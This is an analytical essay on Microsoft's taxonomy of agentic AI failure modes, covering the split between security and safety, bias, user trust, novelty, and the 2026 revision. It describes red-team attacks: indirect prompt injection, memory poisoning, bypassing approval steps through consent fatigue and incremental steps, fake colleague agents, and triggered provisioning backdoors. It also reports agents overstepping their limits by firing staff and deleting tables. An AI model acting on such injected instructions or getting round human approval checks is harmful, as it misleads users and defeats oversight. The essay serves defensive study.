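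- Parasocial relationships. A user with a romantic attachment to an agent suffers when an update resets its personalisation. Information has gone, but only because the owner of the product changed it.
- Insufficient transparency. Employees go to court over their annual rewards, and the company cannot explain the decisions because its agents kept no record of them. Many of the integrity definitions in NIST's glossary include non-repudiation, which means that somebody who did a thing cannot credibly deny it later. Missing records undermine that. On the other hand, the company never had the information, so it did not lose it.
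- User impersonation. An organisation sets up agents that pose as its employees, and a newcomer confides in one, believing it to be a colleague. The same NIST definitions include authenticity, which such an agent lacks. But the organisation intended the deception.
- Hallucinations. If the laboratory equipment that the agent damages is one of its own tools, part of the system may be out of action.

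None of the five would naturally be classed as a security failure. They matter mainly because they show how much interpretation the loss rule needs. The attacker rule almost never needs any, because a reader can tell from one sentence of a scenario whether somebody meant harm.

### An older definition with an attacker in it

Microsoft's security staff have long used definitions that involve an attacker. An earlier version of Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* covers any weakness in a product that an attacker could use to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability "of that product". The company's response centre, which handles reports of security holes, used this wording informally to decide what to work on. Microsoft's current *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* follows MITRE's wording, under which a weakness harms confidentiality, integrity or availability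 "when exploited".

The taxonomy keeps the three properties but no longer mentions an attacker or exploitation. The change makes sense because a vulnerability is a weakness that does damage only if someone exploits it, while a failure is the damage itself, and an agent can fail on its own. After years of using the older wording, the red team may have kept looking for an attacker even after removing the word. This is a guess, but it would explain the pattern in the table.

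### Similar failures in different categories

The attacker's influence is easiest to see by comparing two entries with almost the same outcome. Human-in-the-loop bypass is a security entry and insufficient intelligibility for meaningful consent is a safety entry, but in both, a person approves something they would have refused if they had understood it. In the bypass scenario, an attacker makes an agent repeat a malicious action many times, and the user gives in to the repeated requests. In the consent scenario, the user gets one request, which is too vague to judge.

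Bryan and colleagues describe the leak that follows in the safety entry, but for the bypass they mention only that the attack succeeded. Under the loss rule, the safety entry therefore fits the security category better than the bypass does. The two entries' placement makes sense only if the category depends on whether there is an attacker.

The remedies also overlap. Bryan and colleagues discuss uninformed consent and attacks on approval steps together, under user experience design. In its 2026 update, Microsoft reports that its red team got past approval steps partly through consent fatigue. It recommends basing approval requests on the action the agent is about to take, rather than on the agent's description of it. Such a request would also have shown the user where the sensitive document was going, even though there was no attacker in that case.

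Clearer requests would help an exhausted user less, because they may not read the hundredth request however clear it is. Microsoft recommends watching for unusual numbers of requests to address that problem. These different remedies are a practical reason to keep the two entries separate, but both could sit in the same category.

Excessive agency and misinterpretation of instructions are an even odder pair, since neither involves an attacker. In the example of excessive agency, a manager wants advice and the agent fires someone. In the example of misinterpretation, a user wants to delete one record and the agent deletes the whole table. Each agent does something much more drastic than it was asked to do, and can do so only because it has more power than the job requires.

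Microsoft classifies the dismissal as a security failure and the deleted table as a safety failure, but its definitions imply the reverse. The dismissal harms a person and leaves the data more or less intact, while the deletion destroys data and, as far as the scenario goes, hurts nobody.

The two failures do differ. Bryan and colleagues attribute the dismissal to poor "scoping and direction", meaning that the agent's designers left it too free, and the deletion to a misunderstanding. Limiting what an agent may do is traditionally a job for security engineers, which may be why the HR scenario is classed under security. But limiting what the agent could do would also have saved the table. An agent that helps users with individual records does not need the ability to delete all of them.

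Loss of data provenance and uninformed consent are even more alike. In the provenance scenario, data loses its classified label as it passes between agents, so the system's controls miss it and a user sees information they should not. In the consent scenario, the approval request omits details that would have led the user to stop the email, and a sensitive document reaches the wrong people. Both leaks are accidental, so the loss rule would put both under security and the attacker rule would put both under safety, yet Microsoft separates them. Perhaps the red team saw data labels as part of a security system and approval requests as part of a conversation with the user, but its definitions do not include that difference.

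### Whose data counts

A defender of the taxonomy could better explain the deleted records by reading its definition of a security failure narrowly. The definition covers a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity "of the agentic AI system". If the agent only manages a database that belongs to somebody else, deleting records leaves the system's own instructions, memory and tools unchanged. The emptied database and the deleted table would then be safety failures after all.

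The paper offers some support for placing the database outside the system. Bryan and colleagues write that agentic systems "operate within, and interact with, an environment", and they count a computer as one kind of environment. They expect the kind of failure that emptied the database in systems that can influence "the environment they operate within". But in their example of agents that investigate security alerts, they describe the system as having components for observing its environment, "such as the tools". An agent usually reaches a database through a tool, so the database could be inside or outside the system.

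The narrow reading helps the loss rule a lot. It resolves the two deletions and the doubt about the laboratory equipment, leaving the leaked document as the only clear exception under safety. Excessive agency becomes a clear exception under security, because the HR system is as separate from the agent as the database is. Most of the other security entries still fit. For example, an attacker who gets an agent to fetch data from an outside database has altered "the intent of the system", which is Microsoft's own example of a security failure. The loss rule now clearly fits 20 entries and could fit as many as 25, which is level with the attacker rule.

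But under the narrow reading, the category can again depend on whether there was an attacker. Suppose a company's agent deletes a customer table because it misread a request. This is a safety failure, because the agent is intact and only its environment was harmed. If the agent deletes the same table because an attacker tricked it, this is a security failure, because the attacker subverted the agent. The company loses the same records in both cases, and the category changes only because of somebody's intention.

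The people who own the records would probably find this strange. NIST's standard protects information as well as information systems, including what others collect or maintain on a federal agency's behalf. An agency that lost a table would have lost integrity and availability no matter whose software deleted it. A software company has reason to see the loss differently, because "that product" in the older vulnerability definition is what Microsoft has to repair, and it cannot repair a customer's database by issuing an update. Microsoft both sells and uses agents, so it needs both points of view, but the taxonomy does not tell readers which one to take.

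The wider reading also has a drawback. If the system includes everything an agent can access, a travel-booking agent that books the wrong flight has corrupted the airline's records, and nearly every mistaken action becomes a security failure. A workable definition would have to set the system's boundary somewhere between the agent's own memory and everything the agent can access. It could count any information that people have entrusted to the agent, which would include the managed database but exclude the airline's records.

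### The standard behind "safety"

The safety definition is harder to test because its scope depends on Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard. The version Bryan and colleagues cite, *Responsible AI Standard, v2* (Microsoft, 2022), has 17 goals under six headings: accountability, transparency, fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, and inclusiveness. The taxonomy uses "safety" to cover most of the Standard, although the Standard names safety in only one heading, alongside reliability.

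The Standard fits the 11 safety entries quite well, since nine of them plausibly fall under one of its goals. User impersonation fits best, because one transparency goal is that people should know when they are dealing with an AI system. Another goal, on human oversight, is that the people in charge of a system should understand how it behaves and when to override it, which the vague approval request prevented. Hallucinations and misread instructions come under reliability and safety, and the entries on bias come under fairness.

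No goal obviously covers organizational knowledge loss or parasocial relationships. The closest match for knowledge loss is a requirement that people stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. That requirement addresses the risk of trusting a wrong answer, and it would not help a finance department maintain its skills.

However, the Standard's goals also include AI systems that protect privacy in accordance with Microsoft's Privacy Standard and are secure in accordance with its Security Policy. An AI system that an attacker can subvert therefore falls short of responsible AI by Microsoft's own account. Read literally, the safety definition covers all 16 security entries, including the poisoned email assistant, so the security category falls entirely within the safety category.

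Security entries also relate to the Standard's other goals. An attacker who gets past an approval step defeats the human oversight the Standard requires, and agents that lose the labels on classified data are hard to reconcile with its data governance goal.

A defender could reply that this reads too much into two brief goals. The Standard has pages of requirements on fairness but one sentence each on privacy and security, and those sentences defer to other company policies. Bryan and colleagues write only that the Standard "informed" the scope of responsible AI. They may have meant everything in the Standard except security, which already had its own category.

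That is probably the intent. Safety would then cover only failures that are not security failures. But the leaked document is a security failure on any reading of "the agentic AI system" that includes the documents an agent handles, and the emptied database and the deleted table are security failures on the wider reading. Excluding security failures from the safety definition removes the overlap between the two definitions, but it makes placing these examples under safety harder to defend.

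The rest of the definition does not separate the categories either. Safety failures "typically" result in harm to users or society, but Bryan and colleagues list user harm as a possible effect of all six novel security entries. NIST measures how serious a security loss is partly by harm to people. Under its standard, an agency rates the possible impact of each kind of loss as low, moderate or high, and a loss that could kill somebody is high. In one of NIST's examples, a power plant supplies a large military installation. Nobody would gain much by reading the plant's sensor data, so the impact of losing confidentiality does not apply, but the impact would be high if somebody changed the readings or cut them off.

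On that approach, a single event can involve both the loss and the harm, and so meet both of Microsoft's definitions. An attacker who alters the sensor data causes a loss of integrity, and the blackout that follows may injure people.

Under reliability and safety, the Standard also requires Microsoft's teams to identify predictable failures and their effects on people, and it recommends failure mode and effects analysis for this. Three years later, the red team used that method for the taxonomy, in which more than half of the failures are security failures.

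Microsoft has since rewritten the Standard. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), more than 80 employees from over 30 teams, including security teams, contributed to the new version. The new version has one chapter for AI that Microsoft develops and another for AI that it deploys. Some requirements apply to every system, and others apply only in particular situations, such as agentic AI.

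The new version does not settle whether security is part of responsible AI. Microsoft describes its rules for secure software as an "adjacent" domain with which the Standard aligns, which suggests that security is separate. But the company's central catalogue of AI risks includes security alongside privacy and psychosocial risks, and the web page for its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* still lists "Privacy and Security" among the company's responsible AI principles.

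Microsoft's changes to its rules also affect the taxonomy, because the definition of a safety failure depends on those rules. Parasocial relationships, one of the taxonomy's entries, had no clear place among the 2022 goals. Microsoft has since added a Sensitive Interactions Policy, which requires safeguards against emotional entanglement with AI systems and stronger ones for young people. Parasocial relationships therefore fit the definition much better under the new rules than under the version that Bryan and colleagues cited.

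## Where bias and loss of user trust fall

Bryan and colleagues treat bias as a failure and loss of trust as an effect of failure. Two of the taxonomy's 27 entries cover bias, both under safety, so an agent that schedules meetings unfairly has failed in a way the taxonomy names. Trust has no entry and appears only as "user trust erosion", one of the eight effects.

### Two entries for bias

Harms of allocation in multi-user scenarios, the novel entry, covers agents that must divide something between people. In the sample scenario, an agent manages the calendars of staff around the world without instructions on whose convenience comes first. It favours people in the US, so colleagues elsewhere get worse working hours. Bryan and colleagues trace such preferences to biases in the underlying language model, and expect the problem mainly where an agent must weigh competing priorities without explicit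 rules.

Bias amplification, which the taxonomy lists as an existing failure mode, works through memory. For example, if a user keeps sharing misogynistic views with a personal agent, the agent stores them along with everything else it learns about that person, and in time it promotes those views back to the user. A biased agent can also pass its bias to other agents in a group.

The two entries match a distinction fairness researchers already make. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, separates allocational bias, an unequal distribution of resources or opportunities, from representational bias, stereotyped or demeaning attitudes towards groups. The scheduling agent shows allocational bias, and the misogynistic agent shows representational bias. Allocational harm usually involves higher stakes than the timing of a meeting. The definition in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered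 Large Language Models* (2026) covers unequal access to material resources such as jobs, housing, credit and healthcare, and one of its examples is a model that recommends less prestigious jobs to speakers of marginalised dialects.

In the allocation entry, Bryan and colleagues write that "the bias and prioritization of any user regardless of context should be avoided". This is hard to apply, because an agent with one free slot and two people who want it cannot follow it literally. The sentence probably means that an agent should not favour anyone without a good reason, but the taxonomy does not specify which reasons are good.

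### Dividing $10,000

Lukk's experiment shows how much depends on that decision. He created 600 different appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, using names that suggested the claimant's race and gender. Each appeal contained one of five accounts of how the person came to need money. Some gave no cause, some blamed a layoff or another outside event, and the least sympathetic described something like a drinking problem that the claimant was doing nothing about. Fourteen language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rated the appeals one at a time, ranked them in groups, and divided $10,000 among the members of a group.

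In some groups, the appeals differed only in the claimants' names, so the purpose of the test was easy to guess. The typical model then gave everyone the same amount every time. In other groups, each name came with a different story, and Lukk balanced the combinations across the whole set so that he could still isolate the effect of the names. Here the typical model split the money equally in only 2% of the groups that tested race and 28% of those that tested gender. The average gap in dollars grew too:

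| | Obvious test | Disguised test |
|---|---|---|
| Race | $36 | $121 |
| Gender | $25 | $102 |

These averages leave out the direction of each gap, so they do not show which groups were disadvantaged. Chance variation in a model's answers may also account for part of the increase. Models slightly favoured Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants over white ones when rating appeals individually, but put Asian claimants slightly behind white ones when ranking appeals side by side.

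Lukk considers the bias by race and gender small overall. The claimants' stories mattered much more. People whose need had an outside cause received $469 more on average than people whose need came from an ordinary choice, such as leaving a job. Those people received $691 more than people with a stigmatised cause, such as alcoholism. The manager of a small rent fund might defend such a policy, and others would call it unfair to people with an addiction. It worries Lukk. He shows that the models follow common human judgments about who deserves help, but leaves open whether they should.

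The experiment tested models answering prompts rather than agents at work, and no real claimant gained or lost money. It is good evidence that the conditions for allocation harm exist, but weak evidence of how often deployed agents cause it. The models may have recognised the obvious comparisons as tests or learned to answer that kind of prompt evenly. If either is true, a tester who changes only the names will probably find the agent fairer than its users do.

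### Bias that somebody plants

No one in the two bias scenarios intends the agent to treat people unfairly. In the scenario for targeted knowledge base poisoning, an employee deliberately biases the agent by adding praise for themselves to a store meant for coworkers' feedback, which improves their performance review. The employee can do this because the store's permissions are too loose.

Bryan and colleagues class this as a security failure, in line with their definition. But if the company bases bonuses on reviews, it also allocates them unfairly. This scenario does not mention bonuses, but the scenario for insufficient transparency involves a lawsuit over annual rewards in which employees claim bias and discrimination.

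Suppose a company used agents for both reviews and rewards. A worker who missed out on a bonus could not tell whether the model preferred people like the winner or the winner had cheated. If the company had kept no records, as in the lawsuit scenario, it could not tell either, so it could not choose between the taxonomy's two categories.

One practical reason to keep the cases apart is that they need different checks, and a company that ran only one could still hand out bonuses unfairly. An audit like Lukk's, which changes names to look for differences between groups, would miss the planted praise because that praise helps one person rather than a group. A check on who can write to the feedback store would find the security flaw but would not catch a scheduling agent's preference for Americans.

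Hiring raises the same problem. In one task that Li, Dai and colleagues gave volunteers in *Are You Sure?* (2026), an agent helps a manager choose the best candidate from a set of CVs, and a hidden instruction in the documents changes the ranking. This is indirect prompt injection, so it belongs under security, although the other applicants are harmed just as they would be if the model were biased against their names.

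A biased instruction can also come from someone authorised to instruct the agent. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), researchers had several agents debate how to allocate medical resources and told one of them to discriminate. It was to favour high earners and people in prestigious jobs, and to put citizens ahead of asylum seekers, even if patients with greater clinical need went without care. If an outsider slipped those instructions into a hospital's system, this would be agent compromise, a security entry. If the hospital's managers wrote them, the system would be working as its owner intended. That would still be a failure of responsible AI, so the safety definition covers it. However, the allocation entry concerns biases in the model, and bias amplification would cover only the spread of the prejudice to the other agents.

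An agent's memory makes safety and security failures even harder to tell apart. The misogynistic user described in the taxonomy and an attacker who poisons an agent's memory do nearly the same thing by adding content to memory that changes what the agent does later. They differ in intent, which can be hard to establish when many people share an agent, as with Microsoft's Tay, whose users fed it offensive material partly for fun.

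| Source of the unfairness | Closest entry | Category |
|---|---|---|
| The model favours staff in the US | Harms of allocation | Safety |
| A user's own prejudice returns through memory | Bias amplification | Safety |
| A user plants prejudice in a shared agent on purpose | Memory poisoning | Security |
| An employee plants praise for themselves | Targeted knowledge base poisoning | Security |
| An applicant hides an instruction in a CV | XPIA | Security |
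| An outsider tells the agent to favour the rich | Agent compromise | Security |
| The agent's owner tells it to favour the rich | None | Safety, by definition |

So bias is always a safety failure in the taxonomy only because the taxonomy gives it another name when an attacker causes it.

### Trust and harm in the list of effects

The effects do not separate security failures from safety failures any better. Bryan and colleagues list user trust erosion as an effect of nine of the ten novel failure modes, all six in security and three of the four in safety. The exception is organizational knowledge loss, whose only listed effects are lost knowledge and bad decisions.

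User harm is listed for the same nine entries. A reader who used it to identify safety failures would wrongly include every novel security entry and miss one novel safety entry.

Because trust erosion and user harm always appear together, the list also gives the impression that people lose trust when an agent harms them and keep it otherwise. But in a survey for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 31% of participants reported a significant loss of trust because of false answers from language models, while others reported no change. Some had not known about hallucinations and apparently lost trust during the survey itself, when they saw an example. One wrote that every answer AI had ever given them now made them "feel insecure". The taxonomy does not record this effect because hallucination is an existing entry, and Bryan and colleagues list no effects for existing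 entries.

### Losing trust in an agent that works

The argument for listing loss of trust separately is that users can lose trust even when no other failure on the list has occurred. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) studied agents that offer help without being asked. Some participants used an agent that matched their preference for how far it should go, then departed from it, then matched it again. Their mean trust started at 4.43 and recovered to only 3.43, although they rated the last intervention as appropriate. People were also asked to choose between an agent that did correct work but went against their preferred level of involvement and one that respected that preference but produced work that needed revision. Both correctness and the level of involvement mattered to participants. One wanted to delegate as much as possible, even if the work needed correcting the next day.

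Research on "delegation regret" addresses a similar question. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied trust in OpenClaw, an agent that can send emails, write files and run commands, among 20 people who knew chatbots well but had little experience of agents. The study examined whether dissatisfied users objected to errors or to the agent exceeding what they thought they had authorised. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites work on delegation regret which found that users often regret delegating when an agent oversteps its authority, even if they rate the result as successful.

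These examples are weaker than they first appear, because the taxonomy already covers agents that do more than their users wanted, under excessive agency. Doing less than the user wanted can also lose the user's trust, but it has no obvious place among the 27 entries.

### Trusting an agent that has gone wrong

Users can also trust an agent too much, which the word "erosion" does not cover. Li and colleagues recruited 303 people, 97% of whom said beforehand that they had moderate to high trust in AI systems to do tasks correctly. Each did three of nine tasks with an agent the researchers had compromised. Besides the hiring task, these included booking travel through an agent with a rigged tool and answering email through one that leaked private information. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual and counted "unsure" answers as noticing.

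Among people who had seen only a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed something. A reminder beside every answer raised this to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25%. Only 2.7% of users correctly identified the attack. Those who noticed had started with less trust, averaging 3.68 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.96 for the others. Wary people may look harder, but the study does not show that making people warier would protect them. Li and colleagues also report that over 90% of participants in one group became more cautious after learning about the attacks, but their abstract and introduction differ on whether that group was the people who noticed or the people the agent deceived.

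Users may not lose trust in an agent after seeing it attacked if they don't recognise the attack. *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025) covers agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a person would, and attacks that hide instructions in places such as the fine print. Before and after watching agents face six types of attack, participants said how willing they were to delegate tasks. Their willingness did not change significantly for any of the six, possibly because they had not realised they were watching attacks.

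Bryan and colleagues list trust erosion as a potential effect of every novel security failure mode in the taxonomy. These experiments suggest that it often depends on someone discovering the failure. Until then, the victim may keep trusting the compromised agent, which helps the attacker.

Users can also trust agents too much when no attacker is involved. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) studied 248 people and found that they easily misjudged agents whose plans merely seemed plausible. Bryan and colleagues mention in passing that greater trust in agents makes hallucinations and misread instructions more damaging. Their taxonomy has an entry for organizational knowledge loss, which they call "a subset of overreliance," but none for overreliance itself.

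### OWASP's entry on trust

OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes free security guidance, includes human-agent trust exploitation as the ninth of ten risks on its list for agents. OWASP (2025) describes the list as covering the "most critical security risks". In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) explain this risk with cases in which "confident, polished explanations misled human operators into approving harmful actions". They name a real incident for six of the other nine risks but none for this one.

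Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes the OWASP risk involving user trust as "abusing user trust and authority bias to get unsafe approvals or extract sensitive information". Authority bias is the tendency to defer to apparent experts. The word "abusing" suggests a culprit, but the explanation by Sotiropoulos and colleagues would also fit an agent that is wrong and persuasive. Neither wording covers users who lose trust in an agent, so the OWASP list supports an entry for misplaced trust but not for lost trust.

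Some members of Microsoft's red team helped to review the OWASP list, and Pete Bryan, the taxonomy's first author, sat on its expert review board. In the taxonomy, however, the OWASP entry would fall under two separate failures. Tricking someone into an unsafe approval is human-in-the-loop bypass, a security failure. Getting sensitive information out of a trusting person most resembles user impersonation, a safety failure in which a new employee confides in an agent they mistake for a colleague.

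### Counting one failure twice

The main argument against a trust entry is that it would record the same event again. Suppose the owner of the poisoned email assistant finds out about the forwarded messages and stops using the assistant. The taxonomy already allows two entries for that attack, memory poisoning and XPIA. A trust entry would add a third, even though fixing the assistant's memory would deal with all three. The same would happen with almost every novel failure, because nine of the ten can erode trust.

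Trust is also a state of the user, whereas a failure mode is a way the system fails. A person who reads about hallucinations may stop trusting an accurate assistant even though the assistant hasn't changed. Losing trust can even help users, for example when an unreliable agent's mistake leads them to check its work more carefully. Engineers who tried to prevent that would be working against their users.

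The taxonomy by Mittal and colleagues is a good test of this argument because they built it around users' expectations and had good reason to include trust. They derived 23 types of failure from Reddit posts, then gave 73 experienced agent users five short scenarios each and asked, among other things, how each failure would affect their willingness to delegate again. The answers differed significantly by type of failure. Willingness to delegate is close to trust, and the study measured it as a result of failures rather than listing its loss as a type of failure.

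They do list several behaviours that could mislead users about how much to trust an agent, including expressing more certainty than is justified and giving way to the user despite contrary evidence. Of the 17 people who rated the second behaviour, 15 had experienced it. The list also includes unnecessary requests for permission, which covers at least one way an agent can do less than its user wanted. So some apparent cases of trust lost "with no other failure" may actually involve a failure that Microsoft did not list.

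The taxonomy therefore seems right to treat loss of trust as an effect, but it has a gap around unearned trust. Filling that gap would mean adding a behaviour, such as overstating confidence, rather than a feeling. The hallucination entry covers false information that an agent presents as fact, but not an accurate but one-sided case for a harmful action. Like bias, the new entry would be hard to classify as either safety or security. The red team would probably call it a security failure if the agent oversold a harmful action because of an instruction hidden in a document, and a safety failure if the agent did so by default.

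## Novel and existing failures

When Bryan and colleagues call a failure "novel", they mean something narrower than most readers would expect.

### The test for novelty

A failure is novel if it is unique to agents and nobody has observed it in other generative AI systems, such as chatbots and image generators. Whether it has occurred in other software doesn't matter, so an attack that criminals have used on banks' computers for decades can count as novel if it has never worked on a chatbot.

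The two conditions don't always go together. A failure unique to agents couldn't happen elsewhere, whereas a lack of observations only reflects what people had noticed by April 2025. Bryan and colleagues do not explain how to classify a failure that could occur in a chatbot but had not been reported in one. They write only that novel failures "include" those unique to agents, which suggests that there are others.

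The definition of existing failures covers a wider range of systems than the definition of novel failures. Existing failures are "observable in other AI systems", which include credit-scoring models and trained robots as well as chatbots. A failure seen in robots but never in a chatbot could therefore count as both novel and existing. One of the ten novel entries, the agent that puts its objective before safety, is arguably such a failure.

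### Failures that agents inherit

An agent also has the weaknesses of the model inside it, so the taxonomy implies three groups of failure:

- Failures new with agents, which make up the ten novel entries. For example, an attacker can add a malicious agent to a group of agents, but a chatbot that works alone has no group to infiltrate.
- Inherited failures that agents make worse, which make up the 17 existing entries. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) gives hallucination as an example. A false statement in a chat misleads whoever reads it, but in an agent it can become a wrong instruction to a tool and then influence later steps.
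- Inherited failures that agents leave unchanged, which the paper omits. A model that repeats private details from its training data when somebody asks for them would probably belong here, since the leak is the same with or without an agent.

The line between the last two groups is unclear because Bryan and colleagues describe it in two ways. Their definition of existing failures mentions only "increased risk", but under their stricter statement of limits, an inherited failure counts only if the agent "adds a new element" to it.

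Microsoft's taxonomy explains why agents raise the risk of 17 existing failures. Eight of the explanations mention agents' greater autonomy, which is the only reason given for indirect prompt injection and tool compromise. But autonomy raises the stakes of nearly any mistake. Poor arithmetic does more harm in an agent that pays invoices than in a chatbot, yet the taxonomy has no entry for it. If increased risk is enough for inclusion, the list should be much longer, and if a failure must have a new element, indirect prompt injection might not qualify. The 17 entries are probably best read as the existing failures that Microsoft's red team considered most important.

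### Older precedents for four novel failures

Several of the novel entries resemble failures already known outside generative AI. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a study of open agent systems, sorts security failures into nine classes and takes several of their names from older software security, including supply-chain compromise and the confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its own authority. Four of Microsoft's novel entries have especially clear precedents.

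Agent impersonation is the novel failure closest to an old attack. In the paper's example, an attacker adds an agent called "security_agent" to a system that already has one, and the system passes work to the impostor. Security engineers call this spoofing. It doesn't require a language model, since any software that finds its components by name alone is open to it.

Agents also give an impostor a new way in, because it can persuade them to trust it. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes experiments in which three fake agents with official-sounding names contacted other agents about an invented audit. Each fake agent named the other two as colleagues who could confirm it. Many agents complied, and one sent a list of five real contacts with a summary of each conversation. Their checking procedure looked cautious, but every check led back to the attacker. Microsoft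 Research compares this to a Sybil attack, in which one person runs many false accounts. Security engineers therefore already had a name for this version too, although here the attacker exploited the agents' judgement rather than a list of names.

Agent provisioning poisoning resembles a software supply-chain attack, in which somebody tampers with a product before it reaches its users. In the paper's scenario, an attacker gets into the process that creates new agents and adds text to each one's standing instructions. The text takes effect only when a user's request contains a certain pattern. Microsoft's 2019 list, by Siva Kumar and colleagues, already included both attacks on a model while someone downloads it and backdoors that stay inactive until triggered.

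One difference is that the harmful part is ordinary language, which a scanner looking for malicious code may not recognise. This isn't quite unique to agents, since a company that produces chatbots from a template could have the same problem. The better case for novelty is that agents can create other agents, which the entry also covers. A tampered process could keep producing bad agents with no person involved.

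*SOK*, a survey of supply-chain attacks on agents, describes a related change. Developers choose an ordinary program's parts before releasing it, while an agent may choose a tool or document during a task, so attackers can interfere while it runs. This difference is real but has little to do with provisioning, which happens before an agent starts work.

Automated systems that decide who gets a loan or a job interview are the precedent for harms of allocation. Bryan and colleagues footnote the entry's title with a reference to Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard, which includes goals on fairness. The failure is not unique to agentic AI, since Lukk's generative models only answered prompts and still divided money unevenly. Lukk published a year after the taxonomy, so the red team could truthfully have written in 2025 that nobody had observed the problem.

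An agent's ability to allocate things without being asked is still new. Lukk told his models to share out the money, whereas the calendar agent in the paper was only asked to arrange meetings and had to decide whose evenings to disrupt in the process. An organisation that did not intend to automate an allocation is unlikely to check whether it is fair.

The 2019 list also covers agents that put their objective ahead of safety. Siva Kumar and colleagues called the problem "side effects", meaning that a system disrupts its surroundings while pursuing its goal. For example, a robot trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) knocks over a vase to move a box. Their sources include a 2016 paper by Amodei and co-authors on problems in AI safety. Microsoft's 2025 scenarios are the emptied database and a laboratory agent that has to produce a harmful compound and carries on with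 the experiment even though there are people in the room.

This failure was known in other AI systems, so it fits the definition of an existing failure. But it was apparently unknown in chatbots, so it may also count as a novel one. A defender of the taxonomy could reply that the robot is an agent, since it senses its surroundings and acts on them to achieve a goal. In that case the failure is unique to agents, but it was already well known by 2025, so "novel" would mean specific to agents rather than recent.

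The cause does seem to have changed. The robot's reward formula did not include vases. A language model has learned from a huge amount of human writing, and would probably answer correctly if asked whether it is acceptable to poison laboratory staff. If an agent built on that model poisons them anyway, the fault is more likely to be in how it weighs its instructions against everything else it has learned than in missing information.

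The label "novel" is a poor guide to whether a defence already exists. Impersonation and tampering are old problems with well-tested remedies, and in 2026 Microsoft recommended two of them for agents: cryptographic proof of identity, and signatures that show where a component came from. Engineers have no equally dependable defence against an agent that distributes resources unfairly or harms people while pursuing its goal.

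### The June 2026 revision

Microsoft released version 2.0 of the taxonomy in June 2026. This account rests on the company's post about the revision, not on the revised paper. Microsoft gives four reasons for the update:

- Open-source agents became popular before security had caught up. OpenClaw, released in January 2026, spawned over 2,100 agents within 48 hours. An audit soon found 512 vulnerabilities, and its marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins, some of which stole passwords while posing as trading bots.
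- The Model Context Protocol (MCP) became the usual way to connect models to outside tools. In 2025, the public catalogue of known security flaws gained 99 entries on MCP-related software.
- Agents that operate a computer through its screen went from research into real use, and the 2025 list had no entry for them.
- The red team had spent 12 months attacking agents already in use, so it had evidence that it lacked the year before.

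According to Microsoft, that evidence confirmed some of the 2025 predictions and disproved others. The post does not identify which ones were disproved, so readers can't tell whether any of the original 27 entries should have been removed.

The revision adds seven failure modes:

- Agentic supply chain compromise. Something that an agent takes from a third party, such as a plugin or the description of a tool, contains harmful instructions in plain language.
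- Goal hijacking. Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's final goal, although the attacker never takes it over completely.
- Inter-agent trust escalation. A compromised agent claims a false identity or false permissions, and the agent in charge accepts the claim without checking.
- Computer use agent visual attack. Something on a screen looks harmless to a person but instructs the agent, for example through text too small for people to read.
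- Session context contamination. An attacker introduces information early in a long session that biases the agent's later steps, though no single step sets off an alarm.
- MCP and plugin abuse. An attacker exploits the protocols that connect agents to tools, for instance with a malicious server that overrides the behaviour of trusted ones.
- Capability or architecture disclosure. An agent reveals how it works, such as the names of its tools or what makes it ask for approval.

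The entries overlap. A poisoned tool description could count as supply chain compromise or MCP abuse, and a hidden instruction on a screen could also hijack the agent's goal.

Microsoft calls only supply chain compromise novel, arguing that nobody could attack this way before agents began reading tool descriptions from public registries. Some of the others look like existing failures. Microsoft notes that chatbots also disclose their instructions, though in a chatbot the damage is mostly to reputation. Microsoft writes that version 1.0 has no meaningful precedent for visual attacks, but the red team's earlier work does. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* describes a test in which the team wrote malicious instructions on an image. The model that read the image then gave advice on identity theft it would otherwise have refused to give. The consequences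 are worse with an agent because it can also click on things.

The post does not place the seven under safety or security either. By the 2025 definitions, all of them would probably go under security. Microsoft describes six of them as involving an attacker. The seventh, disclosure, may need only a direct question, but it exposes system information that the owner may want to keep confidential. If Microsoft removed nothing, the list now has 34 entries, 23 under security and the same 11 as before under safety.

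The rest of the post also suggests that the list of safety failures did not grow. The seven entries Microsoft names from the first version are all security failures. Most of the new defences are security measures too, such as locking each outside tool to a specific version and limiting how much outside content can influence a session. But the advice on approval requests would also help with uninformed consent, a safety failure. The revised paper may contain changes to the safety entries that the post doesn't mention.

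### A year of red-team findings

Microsoft describes the results in words and gives no counts.

| Failure mode | Result reported in 2026 | Status in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop bypass | Most consistently exploited, at very high frequency | Existing |
| Indirect prompt injection (XPIA) | High frequency, and the most reliable way in | Existing |
| Memory poisoning | High frequency, often combined with XPIA | Existing |
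| Session context contamination | Highly effective and difficult to detect | Not listed |
| Capability disclosure | Key step towards many of the most damaging attacks | Not listed |

The red team got past approval steps in several ways besides wearing people down with requests. Sometimes the agent decided whether to ask for approval, and the testers influenced that decision. They also reached a harmful result through small steps, none of which clearly needed a review. In several tests, an outside message led to a serious result, such as stolen data, with no human involvement after someone started the agent.

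Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human* reports a similar warning in Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report. Microsoft calls overreliance on human review "a systemic risk", partly because the AI system often decides when to request that review.

The other attacks tended to build on each other. The testers could often learn how an agent worked just by asking it, then plan an attack instead of guessing. One successful injection was enough to poison an agent's memory, and the agent carried the injected instruction into later sessions.

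The three most frequently reported failures were all existing ones, and none of the ten novel entries appears in the findings. Novelty therefore did not predict which failures the red team met most often. This is consistent with the 2025 paper, in which Bryan and colleagues had already singled out XPIA, an existing failure, as potentially the most significant. The findings count against treating the novel entries as the failures to worry about first.

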